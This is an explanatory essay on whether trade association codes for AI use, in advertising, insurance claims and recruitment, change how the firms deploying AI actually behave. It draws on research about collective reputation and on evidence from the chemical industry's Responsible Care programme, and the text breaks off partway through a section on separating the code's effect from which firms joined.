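# Do industry association codes change how AI deployers behave?

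## What is an industry association's AI code, and what would count as changing behaviour?

An industry association's AI code is a set of rules or guidance on using artificial intelligence that a trade association issues to its member firms. Trade associations represent the firms in one line of business, and some have written codes of conduct for generations. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), for example, adopted its advertising code in 1937. Recruitment and advertising bodies published early AI codes in 2023, and several more followed in 2026, as firms took up AI systems that other companies had built. The advertising industry adopted AI quickly. A survey by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a US trade association, found in January 2026 that 83 percent of advertising executives used AI in their creative process, up from 60 percent in the 2024 edition, according to PPC Land's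 *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*.

Supporters hope that codes will spread careful habits faster than legislators can write laws, while sceptics suspect that codes mostly advertise good intentions. To judge who is right, we need to know what a given code requires a firm to do and decide in advance which change in behaviour would count as an effect.

### Deployers, vendors and codes

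An insurer might buy a fraud-detection system that a software company has built from records of past claims. The system scores each new claim for suspicion, and the insurer decides above which score it will hold back payment, which employee will look at the file, and what to tell the claimant.

The insurer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The EU's AI Act has nearly the same definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page: a person, firm or public body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The software company is the vendor, which the Act calls the "provider". A firm that has a system developed for it and puts that system into service under its own name also counts as a provider, so an insurer using a fraud tool it had commissioned and branded as its own would be both provider and deployer.

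Either the vendor or the insurer can cause harm to an honest claimant. The vendor may have trained the system on records that over-represent one neighbourhood among the suspects. The insurer may have set the threshold so low that hundreds of valid claims end up in the fraud queue. The insurer can change the threshold quickly, but it usually cannot retrain the model. A code for deployers therefore deals mainly with what deployers control, which is the choice of system, its settings, the supervision of its output and the treatment of the people affected.

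An association code differs from a firm's own AI policy, which covers only that firm, and from a government-backed code, a voluntary code that a public authority commissions or approves, such as the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. These categories can overlap. Under the EU legislation reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95* page, deployers or the organisations that represent them may draw up codes of conduct, and public bodies are to support voluntary codes based on "clear objectives and key performance indicators". Such indicators let outsiders measure whether anything changed, whereas the main advertising guides leave that measurement to each firm.

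### From guides to binding codes

The most useful way to rank codes is by what happens to a firm that ignores them. Voluntary guides are at the weak end, since a firm may adopt, adapt or ignore them.

The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising*, published on 5 February 2026, is a British example. The association represents advertisers, agencies and media owners, and it wrote the guide under a joint taskforce of government and industry. The guide is for those firms and the technology companies that serve them. Its eight principles are transparency, responsible use of data, fairness, human oversight, societal wellbeing, brand safety, environmental stewardship and continuous monitoring. It also sorts uses of generative AI by their potential harm to consumers. An AI-generated advertisement for gambling, or one with a health claim,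 should go through several reviews and get a senior executive's approval. General creative work without anyone's likeness needs only automated screening and periodic audits. Firms that buy AI tools should examine the vendor's safeguards and check that its data handling meets UK standards.

An annex to the guide sets out "minimum", "better" and "best" practice for each principle. For personal data, the minimum consists of data protection law, the regulator's guidance and the rules on cookies, so a firm that already followed these could meet it without changing anything. For fairness, the minimum adds a basic check for bias before deployment, while "best" practice extends to publishing fairness assessments. Two firms could therefore both truthfully say that they follow the guide while behaving very differently.

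Breaching the guide has no consequences in itself. The guide creates no new rules, and in its launch statement the Advertising Association only invited practitioners to consider adopting it. A misleading advertisement still breaks the UK advertising codes, which the Advertising Standards Authority administers, as it did before the guide existed.

The AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework, which IAB (2026) issued in January for advertisers, agencies, publishers and platforms, is much more specific. The test for disclosure is whether the use of AI creates a material risk of misleading a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-made. In its examples, a retailer that generates pictures of its furniture from prompts, without photographing the furniture or the room, should label them. A supplement company that photographs its real bottle and adds an AI-generated kitchen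 background need not. A cloned voice of a dead celebrity needs a label even when the estate has agreed. Advertisers should also embed metadata in the file that records whether the use met the threshold and whether they applied a label. Each firm should name an "AI Disclosure Lead" within 60 days and run a short checklist before every launch.

Under the framework, the advertiser is responsible and cannot delegate that responsibility. The IAB has no authority to enforce the framework, but it hopes platforms will use the metadata to flag or reject unlabelled advertisements. A second version, also voluntary, replaced the first on 18 August 2026. It lets US advertisers choose between a text label and a sparkle icon, whereas in January the IAB had preferred text. When it announced the new version, the IAB said that law takes precedence over self-regulation. The two conflict in places. For example,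 PPC Land notes that an authorised voice clone of a living celebrity in an ordinary endorsement needs no label under the framework but can need one under the EU's AI Act.

The ICC's *Responsible AI in marketing*, published in March 2026, explains how the chamber's existing advertising code applies to anyone who uses AI to create, target or deliver marketing. Marketers have to disclose their use of AI only where silence would mislead. An AI label ordinarily does not excuse a claim that is false for some other reason. Marketers should normally get permission before they generate the likeness of a real person. They remain responsible for their communications when they outsource the work, and vendors owe them "reasonable transparency" about the systems they sell. The guidance has two checklists, one for organisations and one for individual marketers, which include questions such as who in the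 firm has ultimate responsibility for AI output and how the firm will keep the evidence behind AI-generated claims.

The guide carries no penalty, but the code behind it has some force. According to ICC's *Marketing and advertising*, almost 50 national self-regulatory codes use the ICC code as their benchmark, and consumers can complain to the national bodies free of charge. The ICC also wants industry contracts to include a clause committing the parties to respect those bodies' decisions. But these complaints start from a published advertisement, so they are a poor way to find out whether the firm ever filled in the checklist.

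Some codes go a step further and ask firms to sign. A working group of 127 experts, led by the consultant Eddie Longworth, produced the UK's voluntary code on AI in insurance claims, which dates from 31 January 2024. It is therefore not strictly an association code, though it serves the same purpose. Organisations and individuals in the claims business, including suppliers, can choose to sign it. According to Verisk's *A groundbreaking code of conduct for insurance claims handling using ai* (2024), signatories undertake to make decisions explainable, to record and audit them, and to let a claimant who challenges an AI-led decision speak to a skilled human who can explain it. Laird, a firm of assessors that signed, lists regular audits for bias among the commitments. In the fraud-detection case, a claimant whose payment the insurer has held back should therefore be able to speak to someone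 who can explain why.

The code has no legislative or regulatory basis, as City AM's *Working group launches code of conduct for insurance market when using AI* reported at the launch. Kevin Crawford of the technology firm Endava told Insurance Times that the code had no penalties for breaking it. Signatories may use its logo free of charge in their marketing. By May 2024 it had over 100 corporate and individual signatories, according to DWF, a law firm that helped to draft it. They included the insurers Allianz, Covea and Ecclesiastical. Unlike a guide, a signed code leaves a public list of who promised what.

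A binding code is one that firms must follow as a condition of membership. The World Employment Confederation, a global body for employment agencies, adopted ten AI principles in March 2023 and says it requires members to apply them in their products, services and partnerships (*WEC adopts Code of Ethical Principles in the use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Its constitution also obliges members to follow its general code, according to its *Code of Conduct*, which mentions no penalty for a breach.

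Britain's Recruitment & Employment Confederation (REC) can penalise members that breach its *Code of practice*, but the code has no clause on AI. Breaches go to a complaints and disciplinary procedure, corporate members must pass a compliance test every two years, and the REC has expelled at least one agency, for reasons unrelated to AI. A member whose screening software rejected older applicants might well breach the code's ban on unjustified discrimination, but it would be harder to discipline a member just for buying the software without asking any questions about it.

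The strongest kind of code adds third-party verification, in which a body other than the firm or its association checks compliance. The Dutch insurers' AI framework is the case most worth following because it binds members and is the subject of an independent audit.

A code's strength in this sense is separate from its precision. The IAB's framework specifies even the contrast ratio of a label, 4.5 to 1, but no one has to follow it. Signatories to the claims code promise to uphold "the highest standards of behaviour and ethical responsibility", a weightier commitment that is almost impossible to check. A penalty is of little use unless the rule is precise enough for someone to find a breach.

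### Four things that might change

"Changing behaviour" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next. Suppose the insurer with the fraud-detection system adopts a code that requires a human to review every claim the system flags.

The company may change its written policy by adding a paragraph that commits it to human review. Anyone can verify this by reading the document, and the change takes almost no effort. The company may also change its internal procedure, so that the claims software sends flagged files to a named team, the team is trained, and a manager signs off the quarterly figures. An auditor can check this from workflow settings and training records.

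Daily practice is what the reviewers do when they are busy. They may open each file, call the claimant and overrule the system when it is wrong, or they may click "confirm" after eight seconds. Someone has to look at logs, sit with the team or slip test cases into the queue to find out which they do. Outcomes are how many honest claimants lose money or wait months, and whether this happens to some groups more than others.

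Researchers use "decoupling" to mean a gap between policy and practice, or between practice and outcome. The gap between practice and outcome is easy to overlook because everyone involved may be acting in good faith. For example, diligent reviewers will still turn away honest claimants if the reviewers see only the record that misled the software. In advertising, the IAB warns of an "implied-truth effect", in which people who see labels on some content come to trust unlabelled content more. Consumers might therefore become more credulous about unlabelled content even if every advertiser labelled correctly.

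Most provisions in the current codes concern policy and procedure, such as naming a responsible person, using a checklist, setting an approval path and recording decisions. These are reasonable, and daily practice is unlikely to improve without them, but they are also the easiest to adopt for show. Following a code begins to cost money when daily practice has to change. PPC Land reports that the second version of the IAB's code cites a finding from New York University's Stern business school that telling people an advertisement was made with generative AI cut its click-through rate by 31.5 percent. A marketing team with a sales target therefore has a motive to decide that a borderline case needs no label.

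Even where a code provides for measurement, it may not directly measure the harm it is meant to prevent. The IAB's framework exists to prevent consumers from forming false beliefs about what they see. The pilots in its second version track whether people notice the labels, how the labels affect clicks and sales, and how much time the decisions take, but none of these figures directly measures whether consumers form false beliefs.

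### Members, non-members and an invented example

Even if measured outcomes improved after a code came in, that would not be enough to show that the code changed behaviour. The following figures are invented. Harm is the number of honest claims that insurers refuse as fraudulent, on an index that starts at 100 for both groups of firms.

| Invented example | Before the code | After the code | Change |
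|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Non-members | 100 | 65 | −35 |

The members' fall of 30 percent is no evidence that the code helped, because firms outside the code improved by 35 percent. An association that looked only at its own members could accurately report the fall and miss this comparison. Whatever drove the general fall, such as better software from vendors, a new law or a newspaper scandal, evidently affected members and non-members alike. The usual way to estimate the code's contribution is to subtract the non-members' change from the members' change: −30 − (−35) = +5. Members ended five points worse than if they had kept pace with the others.

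It also doesn't prove that the code did harm. The subtraction assumes that, without the code, members would have changed as much as non-members did, which may be false. Non-members may have read the code and copied it, and the comparison would then hide a real benefit. Or members may have joined because they expected problems.

This last possibility is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the code and can be mistaken for its result. Selection can also make a code look more effective than it is. If the invented figures were instead 60 for members and 100 for non-members, both before and after the code, a comparison made only at the end would show 40 percent less harm among members, even though the whole difference existed before they signed. Firms that are already careful may find a code of careful conduct easy to sign. The opposite pattern,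 in which poor performers join because membership hides their record, is called adverse selection.

A fair test therefore needs figures for both groups, from before and after, using the same definition of harm. Each of these is hard to get for AI codes. If firms can adopt a guide without signing it, there is no list of adopters to compare with other firms. Signed and binding codes make adopters easier to identify. Firms also hold most of the records of harm, and a good code may increase the harm recorded at first. For example, an insurer that starts to audit its fraud system will find wrongful refusals it didn't count before, and claimants will appeal once they learn that they can.

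Timing can also make it hard to tell whether a code changed behaviour. Google added an AI label setting to its advertising products in July 2026, the EU's labelling duties for AI content began to apply on 2 August, and the IAB released the second version of its code on 18 August. An advertiser that started labelling that August had at least three possible reasons to do so.

### Three views of what codes do

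Supporters of codes argue that they spread good practice to firms that lack expertise. Many firms that buy AI have no specialist to tell them what to ask a vendor or when a human should check the output, and an association can work this out once for all of them. The Advertising Association wrote its guide partly for people new to the technology and issued a shorter version for small businesses. Nutan Rajguru of Verisk, a vendor of claims software, told Insurance Times that general principles are the place to start because uses of AI vary too much for detailed rules. On this view, a code can work without penalties, and small and inexperienced firms should improve the most. Much of the recorded praise for codes comes from people who helped write them or adopted them early, so it is evidence of little more than what those people hope for.

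On one view, codes serve mostly as signals, because a free logo with no penalty attracts firms that intend to change nothing. The signal may also be meant for legislators. The IAB told its members in January that early adoption would help the industry "avoid regulatory mandates", and MediaPost's *IAB's AI Disclosure Rules Seek To Calm Regulators, Consumers* remarked that cynics might see the framework as a way to head off regulators with stronger powers. Using a voluntary code to prevent, delay or weaken a law is called pre-emption. If this view is right, we would expect firms to change their written policies but not their daily practice. But an industry that wants to keep regulators away may have to improve to convince them, so the motive alone does not settle whether practice changes.

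Others hold that codes work only with outside pressure from regulators, customers, platforms or auditors. EMARKETER's *IAB's AI disclosure framework* argues that the advertising framework has an effect only where agencies choose to adopt it, and that it lacks audits, penalties and mandates from platforms. Crawford was less critical of the insurance claims code. He thought penalties might not be necessary yet, but recommended that insurers do the work alongside the UK's Consumer Duty, which is mandatory. If this view is right, the same text will have an effect in one market and none in another, depending on the outside pressure in each. The code's own effect is also hard to isolate, because the pressure might have changed firms' behaviour without any code.

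## Why would competing firms bind themselves to a common code?

A code of conduct costs its members money, and much of the benefit can go to their rivals. An insurer that pays staff to review every claim its fraud software flags has higher costs than a competitor that relies on the software alone, yet both gain if the public trusts insurers' use of AI. The main explanation for why firms still join is collective reputation, the standing that firms in an industry share because outsiders cannot tell them apart.

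### How firms come to share a reputation

The economist Jean Tirole gave collective reputation its first formal treatment in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), a working paper that became a journal article in 1996. He argues that a group's reputation matters only when outsiders can see part of what its members have done. If outsiders saw everything, they would judge each member only on its own record. If they saw nothing, no member would gain by behaving well.

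In Tirole's model, buyers decide whether to trust a supplier with sensitive work. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating now against the loss of trust later. If most suppliers have been honest, buyers trust anyone without a known bad record, which gives the calculating suppliers a reason to keep a clean one. When most have cheated, buyers suspect everybody, so a clean record brings little benefit and the calculating suppliers cheat, confirming the suspicion. A single bad period can turn trust in a group into lasting distrust, because those who cheated have less to lose by cheating again and newcomers meet too much suspicion to benefit from honesty.

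Tirole wrote mainly about people in groups, such as officials in a country or workers in a firm. In 2002, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett extended the idea to whole industries and called the result a "reputation commons", by analogy with a shared pasture that each herder has an incentive to overgraze. Barnett and King (2008) explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that a reputation commons exists whenever one firm's actions change how people judge another firm. The analogy with Tirole's workers is imperfect, because an employer can dismiss a careless worker, but a firm expelled from its association stays in the industry, and the public may still link it with the others.

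Barnett and King collect several cases of such spillovers. After news of contaminated spinach, sales of all salad products suffered. One company's drug recall lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

Firms can also be penalized for harm that others in their industry caused. The US government could not establish which chemical companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up. Campaigners, too, can penalize a whole industry. *Postcards from the Edge* (Berchicci and King, 2007) describes how the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, started a boycott of all albacore tuna, although some companies bought their fish from waters where tuna fishing did not endanger porpoises.

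A careful firm might try to set itself apart by publishing its own record. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, doubts that this works. Outsiders can learn little from one firm's figures without others to compare them with, and disclosing more also gives critics more to examine. If only one insurer published its rate of wrongful fraud accusations, readers could not tell whether other insurers did worse.

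### Why each firm leaves the safeguard to its rivals

A shared reputation gives firms a reason to want a code, but it doesn't give any one firm a reason to pay for good conduct. In an invented example, a scandal at any one of fifty equal firms would cost each of them 2 million euros, or 100 million in total. One firm can lower the chance of a scandal by one percentage point if it spends 200,000 euros on a safeguard, such as a team that checks its AI system's decisions. This would reduce the group's expected losses by 1 million euros, but the firm's own by only 20,000.

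| Invented example: one firm buys the safeguard | Euros |
|---|---|
| Expected gain to all fifty firms (1% of 100 million) | 1,000,000 |
| Expected gain to the firm that pays (1% of 2 million) | 20,000 |
| Cost to the firm that pays | 200,000 |
| Shortfall for the firm that pays | 180,000 |

The safeguard's benefit to the industry is five times its cost, but the firm would lose 180,000 euros by buying it, so it will not.

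An agreement could make everyone better off. Suppose twenty firms buy the safeguard and the effects add up. The chance of a scandal falls by twenty percentage points, which is worth 400,000 euros to every firm in the industry. Each of the twenty has spent 200,000 euros, so it gains 200,000 overall, while the other thirty firms gain the full 400,000 without spending anything. Each of the twenty could also quietly drop the safeguard, saving 200,000 euros and losing only 20,000 in protection. Benefiting from others' effort without contributing is called free riding.

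This result depends on the firms being equal. If one firm would bear more than a fifth of the total loss, its own gain would exceed 200,000 euros and it would buy the safeguard whatever the others did. We would therefore expect codes where a few large firms dominate, and Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports roughly this pattern. Of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, only about seven had written codes of environmental management. Most were in industries that the public distrusted, and the chemical, oil and forestry industries each had a few very large firms. These industries also sold mainly to other manufacturers, so the public was more familiar with their accidents than with their products. Drug makers had no such code, although one study had linked the side effects of medicines to more than 100,000 American deaths a year. Nash attributes this to patients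 experiencing the benefits of medicines directly.

AI deployers only partly fit this pattern. Insurers and employment agencies deal with the public under their own names, which should make it easier to blame the right firm. But a customer who cannot see how any insurer's software works has little reason to assume that other insurers are more careful than the one at fault.

The example also assumes that each safeguard helps equally. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, meaning that its level depends on the worst contributor. If so, careful firms gain little from becoming even more careful. They would do better to spend the money on helping or pressuring the worst firm, and an association is a convenient place to do this.

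### When membership is an informative signal

A code might close the 180,000-euro gap if customers, insurers or regulators treated members better than non-members. They have reason to do so only if membership is a signal from which they can learn something about a firm that they could not otherwise observe. The economist Michael Spence worked out the conditions for such signals in 1973, using the case of job applicants. The essential one is that the signal must be easier for good performers to acquire than for bad ones. Applying his theory to codes, Barnett and King add that careful firms must find membership worth the cost, that someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance, and that outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms.

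Suppose that ten firms in the invented industry bought the safeguard years ago for their own reasons. A new code now requires it, an auditor checks that members have it, and each member gains 150,000 euros because customers prefer members. The ten careful firms join at almost no extra cost. A careless firm would have to spend 200,000 euros on the safeguard to gain 170,000, including the 20,000 of protection, so it stays out. Customers can now rely on membership to identify the firms that were already careful, but no firm has changed its behaviour.

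If customers' preference for members were worth more than 180,000 euros, careless firms would buy the safeguard to join, and the code would change what they do. Without the auditor, a careless firm could sign, skip the safeguard and still collect the reward, so customers would learn nothing from membership. A high joining fee would not solve this, since careful and careless firms would pay the same. The UK's code on AI in insurance claims offers a free logo and has no penalties, so little in its design makes signing more expensive for a careless insurer than for a careful one.

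Some codes aim to set participating firms apart rather than protect a whole industry, and the two purposes appeal to different firms. Nash describes a voluntary environmental programme of the American textile manufacturers' association, which about a third of members joined. Those that joined tended to supply companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes and could reward suppliers by buying from them.

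### Adverse selection, moral hazard and the smoke screen

If nobody checks compliance, a code can do harm as well as fail to inform. King and Lenox (2000) describe two dangers in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, their study of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's programme of conduct codes. One is adverse selection, in which poor performers join for cover. The other is moral hazard, in which members reduce their effort once membership protects them. For example, a careless insurer might sign an AI code just before journalists start asking about its fraud software, and a careful insurer that has signed might cut its review team because the code's logo already reassures customers.

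King and Lenox also describe a "smoke screen". Without a common code, firms respond to public pressure in different ways, and the differences help outsiders tell which firms are serious. One might publish its error rates while another only issues a press release. Once all of them adopt the same code, these clues disappear. Membership then protects a firm, because after an accident it can cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. This protection lasts only as long as outsiders find it hard to measure what members actually do.

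King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other US chemical firms. About 130 of roughly 1,500 firms belonged in 1990. Large firms, firms whose business was mostly chemicals, and well-known firms were more likely to be members. The researchers judged how well known a firm was by asking business students which names and brands they recognised. All three kinds of firm have more to lose from a bad industry reputation, so their membership fits the theory of the reputation commons. But firms that polluted more than others of their size and sector were also more likely to belong, which fits adverse selection. King and Lenox found little sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

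Lenox divides members into "leaders", such as Dow and DuPont, which follow the programme, and "laggards", which do not. Non-members include "free riders", which do nothing, and "loners", which improve on their own and may avoid the programme because its laggards would damage their reputation. Comparing members with non-members mixes leaders with laggards and free riders with loners, so a small average difference could conceal large effects on some firms.

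### How a code could work without penalties

Institutional theorists, who study how shared rules and expectations shape organisations, think this arithmetic holds too much fixed. An association may be able to change the cost of the safeguard, the consequences of skipping it and what managers care about.

Peer pressure gives firms a reason not to skip the safeguard. King and Lenox point out that a chief executive whose company lags can be embarrassed in a closed meeting of other chief executives, without any formal penalty. The chemical association came to rely on this pressure. Nash reports that in 1996 it began giving a board committee the names of lagging firms, and board members and staff then contacted those firms' managers. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure,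 so it was evidently uncomfortable, but firms could also escape it by leaving.

Sharing know-how lowers the cost of following a code. Each Responsible Care code listed about 15 practices, and the association ran workshops on how to carry them out. This help matters most if firms are overlooking improvements that would pay for themselves. Berchicci and King review research suggesting that firms often overlook them, partly because the employees who know about waste have no reason to report it. In the invented example, if advice from other members cut the cost of the safeguard from 200,000 euros to 15,000, every firm would buy it out of self-interest. Many AI deployers are new to the technology, so sharing know-how may be the most promising route for their codes. For example, they can easily copy a sensible list of questions for vendors.

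New norms change what managers want. The Responsible Care codes extended a chemical company's responsibility beyond its plant site to the whole life of its products. A manager who comes to see this responsibility as part of the job will accept it without calculating whether it earns the firm 20,000 euros. Similarly, a claims manager who thinks no honest customer should lose money to a software error will want the review team even if no outsider asks about it.

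The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities have managed shared fisheries, forests and water supplies without a state to force them. But some communities enforced their rules through sabotage. Lenox notes that in some New England harbours, lobstermen who overfished had the buoys cut from their traps. Companies cannot lawfully sabotage a rival, and competition law also limits joint boycotts. Large chemical firms may have had a lawful way to enforce a code, because they bought from many smaller firms and could demand compliance as customers. Barnett and King observe that the evidence that they did so is only anecdotal.

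A common code works better when members can see what the others are doing. An insurer does not normally know the score at which a rival's software withholds payment, or how long the rival's reviewers spend on each file. Members can share know-how without this information, but they cannot easily shame a firm for conduct they do not see.

If peer pressure, know-how and norms outweigh opportunism, members should improve faster than non-members, and the worst members should improve most. If opportunism is stronger, members should improve more slowly. King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care members cut their pollution faster than non-members, and Berchicci and King report similarly discouraging results for weakly enforced programmes among ski resorts and hotels.

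### Did Responsible Care protect the industry's reputation?

A code can do what its founders wanted without improving conduct. On 3 December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and alarmed the whole industry. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled the lesson that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's US trade association adopted Responsible Care as a binding code in 1989.

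Barnett and King tested whether the programme reduced the damage that one firm's accident did to others. They searched newspapers for accidents at US chemical plants and refineries from 1980 to 2000 and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. Their sample contained 735 firms with chemical operations. For each accident, they estimated how the other firms' share prices would normally have moved with the stock market over the next five days, and measured how far the actual prices differed. A fall below the expected price suggests that investors thought the accident would cost the other firm money, for example through new regulation or lost sales.

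| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business after a typical accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | negligible |

The theory of the reputation commons predicts this pattern. After a disaster made firms more dependent on one another's conduct, they created a code, and the dependence weakened.

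Barnett and King then asked which firms benefited. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the association hurt other firms more than an accident at a non-member did. Once the programme existed, that extra harm disappeared. But when another firm had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. Responsible Care contained the damage from its members' accidents, which benefited the whole industry, but it did not act as a signal that shielded careful firms from the mistakes of others.

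The evidence for the timing is weaker than the table may suggest. Only about 4 percent of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the figure of 0.3 percent rests on few accidents. The study also had no comparison industry without a code. Public anger might have faded anyway, although Barnett and King added the number of days since Bhopal to their analysis and found that it did not explain the results. Investors may also have become better at telling firms apart, since US factories had to report their toxic emissions publicly from 1987. The link to members' accidents in particular makes the programme a more likely cause, and that link remained when the researchers allowed for differences between years.

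Even if the programme was the cause, share prices measure investors' expectations, not plant safety. Barnett and King suspect that much of the effect came from communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours and talked to local officials, and the association spent millions on advertising. The study did not measure any of this directly. If they are right, an industry can repair its reputation by reassuring people, whether or not its members behave better. An AI code that calmed the public about insurers' software could likewise be worth its cost to insurers without helping wrongly accused claimants.

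Why firms paid for a benefit that non-members received free remains a puzzle. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, compared two explanations using ten years of data on the chemical industry. Firms might take part to gain something that only participants receive, or to sustain a programme that helps everyone. The evidence fitted the second explanation.

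This is partly self-interested. In the fifty-firm example, a member that drops out loses only 20,000 euros of protection if the other nineteen carry on. But if its departure would make the whole agreement collapse, it would lose all 400,000, so it is better off paying 200,000 to stay. Lenox argued in 2003 that Responsible Care would probably have collapsed without its leading firms. Such firms have a strong reason to remain members and be seen supporting the code, but less reason to make sure every other member follows it, as long as the public stays reassured.

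## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner or safer?

Responsible Care's codes promised cleaner and safer plants, and several research teams have tested that promise on thousands of US plants. None found that the programme made members' plants cleaner than similar non-member plants, and two found signs that it made them dirtier. The evidence on accidents is more favourable but less certain. One team estimated that the programme prevented most of the serious accidents its members would otherwise have had, but another could not reproduce the result with later data. From 2005, members had to pass outside audits, which made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents.

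### What members had to do

The US programme began in October 1989, when the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, ratified it. Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response and relations with neighbours, pollution prevention, preventing leaks and explosions, employee health and safety, chemical transport, and product safety after sale.

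King and Lenox point out that the codes specified what firms should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or phasing out a solvent, but also by using less paper in its offices. Firms were to "move at the pace that's right for them", according to an association publication. Each firm chose its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report that its chief executive signed.

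Nobody outside the industry checked these reports. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade after the launch it had expelled none. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Early surveys suggested that the codes had not reached everyone in the plants. In 1992 the campaign group Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that in the association's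 own 1995 survey, 35 percent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was. These surveys cannot replace data on emissions, because a plant can cut its pollution without its staff knowing the programme's name.

### How to compare one chemical plant with another

Those data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public US government record of the toxic emissions that larger manufacturing plants have had to report since 1987. King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 chemical plants for 1987 to 1996, including the three years before the programme took effect.

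Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so the researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals according to the smallest spill that must legally be reported, rather than simply adding up the pounds. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

Plants also differ in size and in what they make. For each narrow sector and each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant with a given workforce would normally emit, using the formula E* = α + β₁s + β₂s², where s is the plant's size and α, β₁ and β₂ are numbers fitted to that sector's data. A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus E*, on a standardised scale. A positive score means the plant pollutes more than is normal for its size and sector. A firm's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting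 for more.

Each sector's average on this scale is always zero, so the scale can show that one firm has improved relative to another but not that the whole sector has become cleaner. To track overall progress, the researchers also calculated the percentage by which each firm's toxicity-weighted emissions fell from one year to the next.

### Did members clean up faster than other firms?

Members started dirtier than similar firms, and between 1990 and 1996 they improved more slowly. On the relative scale, they fell behind non-members of similar size, sector and starting position by 0.045 points a year. The gap is small, since firms' scores typically differed from the average by about 0.8 points. But if membership made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred.

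Members might still have differed from other firms in ways the researchers had not measured, such as the age of their equipment. A fixed-effects model controls for differences that stay the same over time by comparing each firm only with itself, in its years as a member and its years outside. A firm that belonged throughout the period has no years outside, so it contributes nothing to the estimate. The result therefore depends on the few firms that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms in those years.

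With fixed effects, the result was no longer statistically significant. In the comparison of firms, the estimated gap between members and non-members widened from 0.045 to 0.070 points a year, but its margin of error grew more. In the comparison of individual plants, the gap shrank from 0.021 points to 0.009. Too few firms had changed membership status to settle whether members fell behind, so King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members down. They were more confident that it did not speed them up.

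They also ran a test that did not depend on firms changing status during the programme. Because the association existed long before Responsible Care, they could check whether its members' progress sped up after 1989 and compare this with the change at other firms. The results below come from adding up their estimates.

| Change in the yearly rate of emission cuts, 1990–96 compared with 1987–89 (percentage points) | Non-members | Members | Difference |
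|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | +10.8 | +1.7 | −9.1 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | +11.9 | +1.1 | −10.8 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 | −7.4 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | +19.3 | +10.7 | −8.6 |

Non-members began cutting their emissions much faster after 1989, while members barely sped up. All four differences are statistically significant, including those estimated with fixed effects. This is the study's strongest evidence against the programme, although the earlier period covers only the first three years in which companies had to report their emissions.

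The programme may still have helped in a way that this comparison does not show. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to firms outside the association, which then cleaned up under pressure. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did. If so, they would have looked dirtier in 1990 than they were, and would have had fewer easy improvements left to make.

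The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50 percent over the period, but the comparison with non-members gives no reason to credit the code. Membership also explains little of the variation in yearly progress, in either direction. All the factors in the researchers' models together accounted for only 2 to 7 percent of it, partly because emissions tend to fall in jumps when a plant installs new equipment.

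### Separating the code's effect from the firms that joined

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of members with non-members can be misleading. The code can look less effective than it was if firms with old plants joined to deflect criticism, or more effective if other members had already planned to cut their emissions.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this selection effect. The ideal experiment would assign membership by lottery, so that members and non-members were alike at the start. They instead used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not otherwise affect the pollution of the plant under study.

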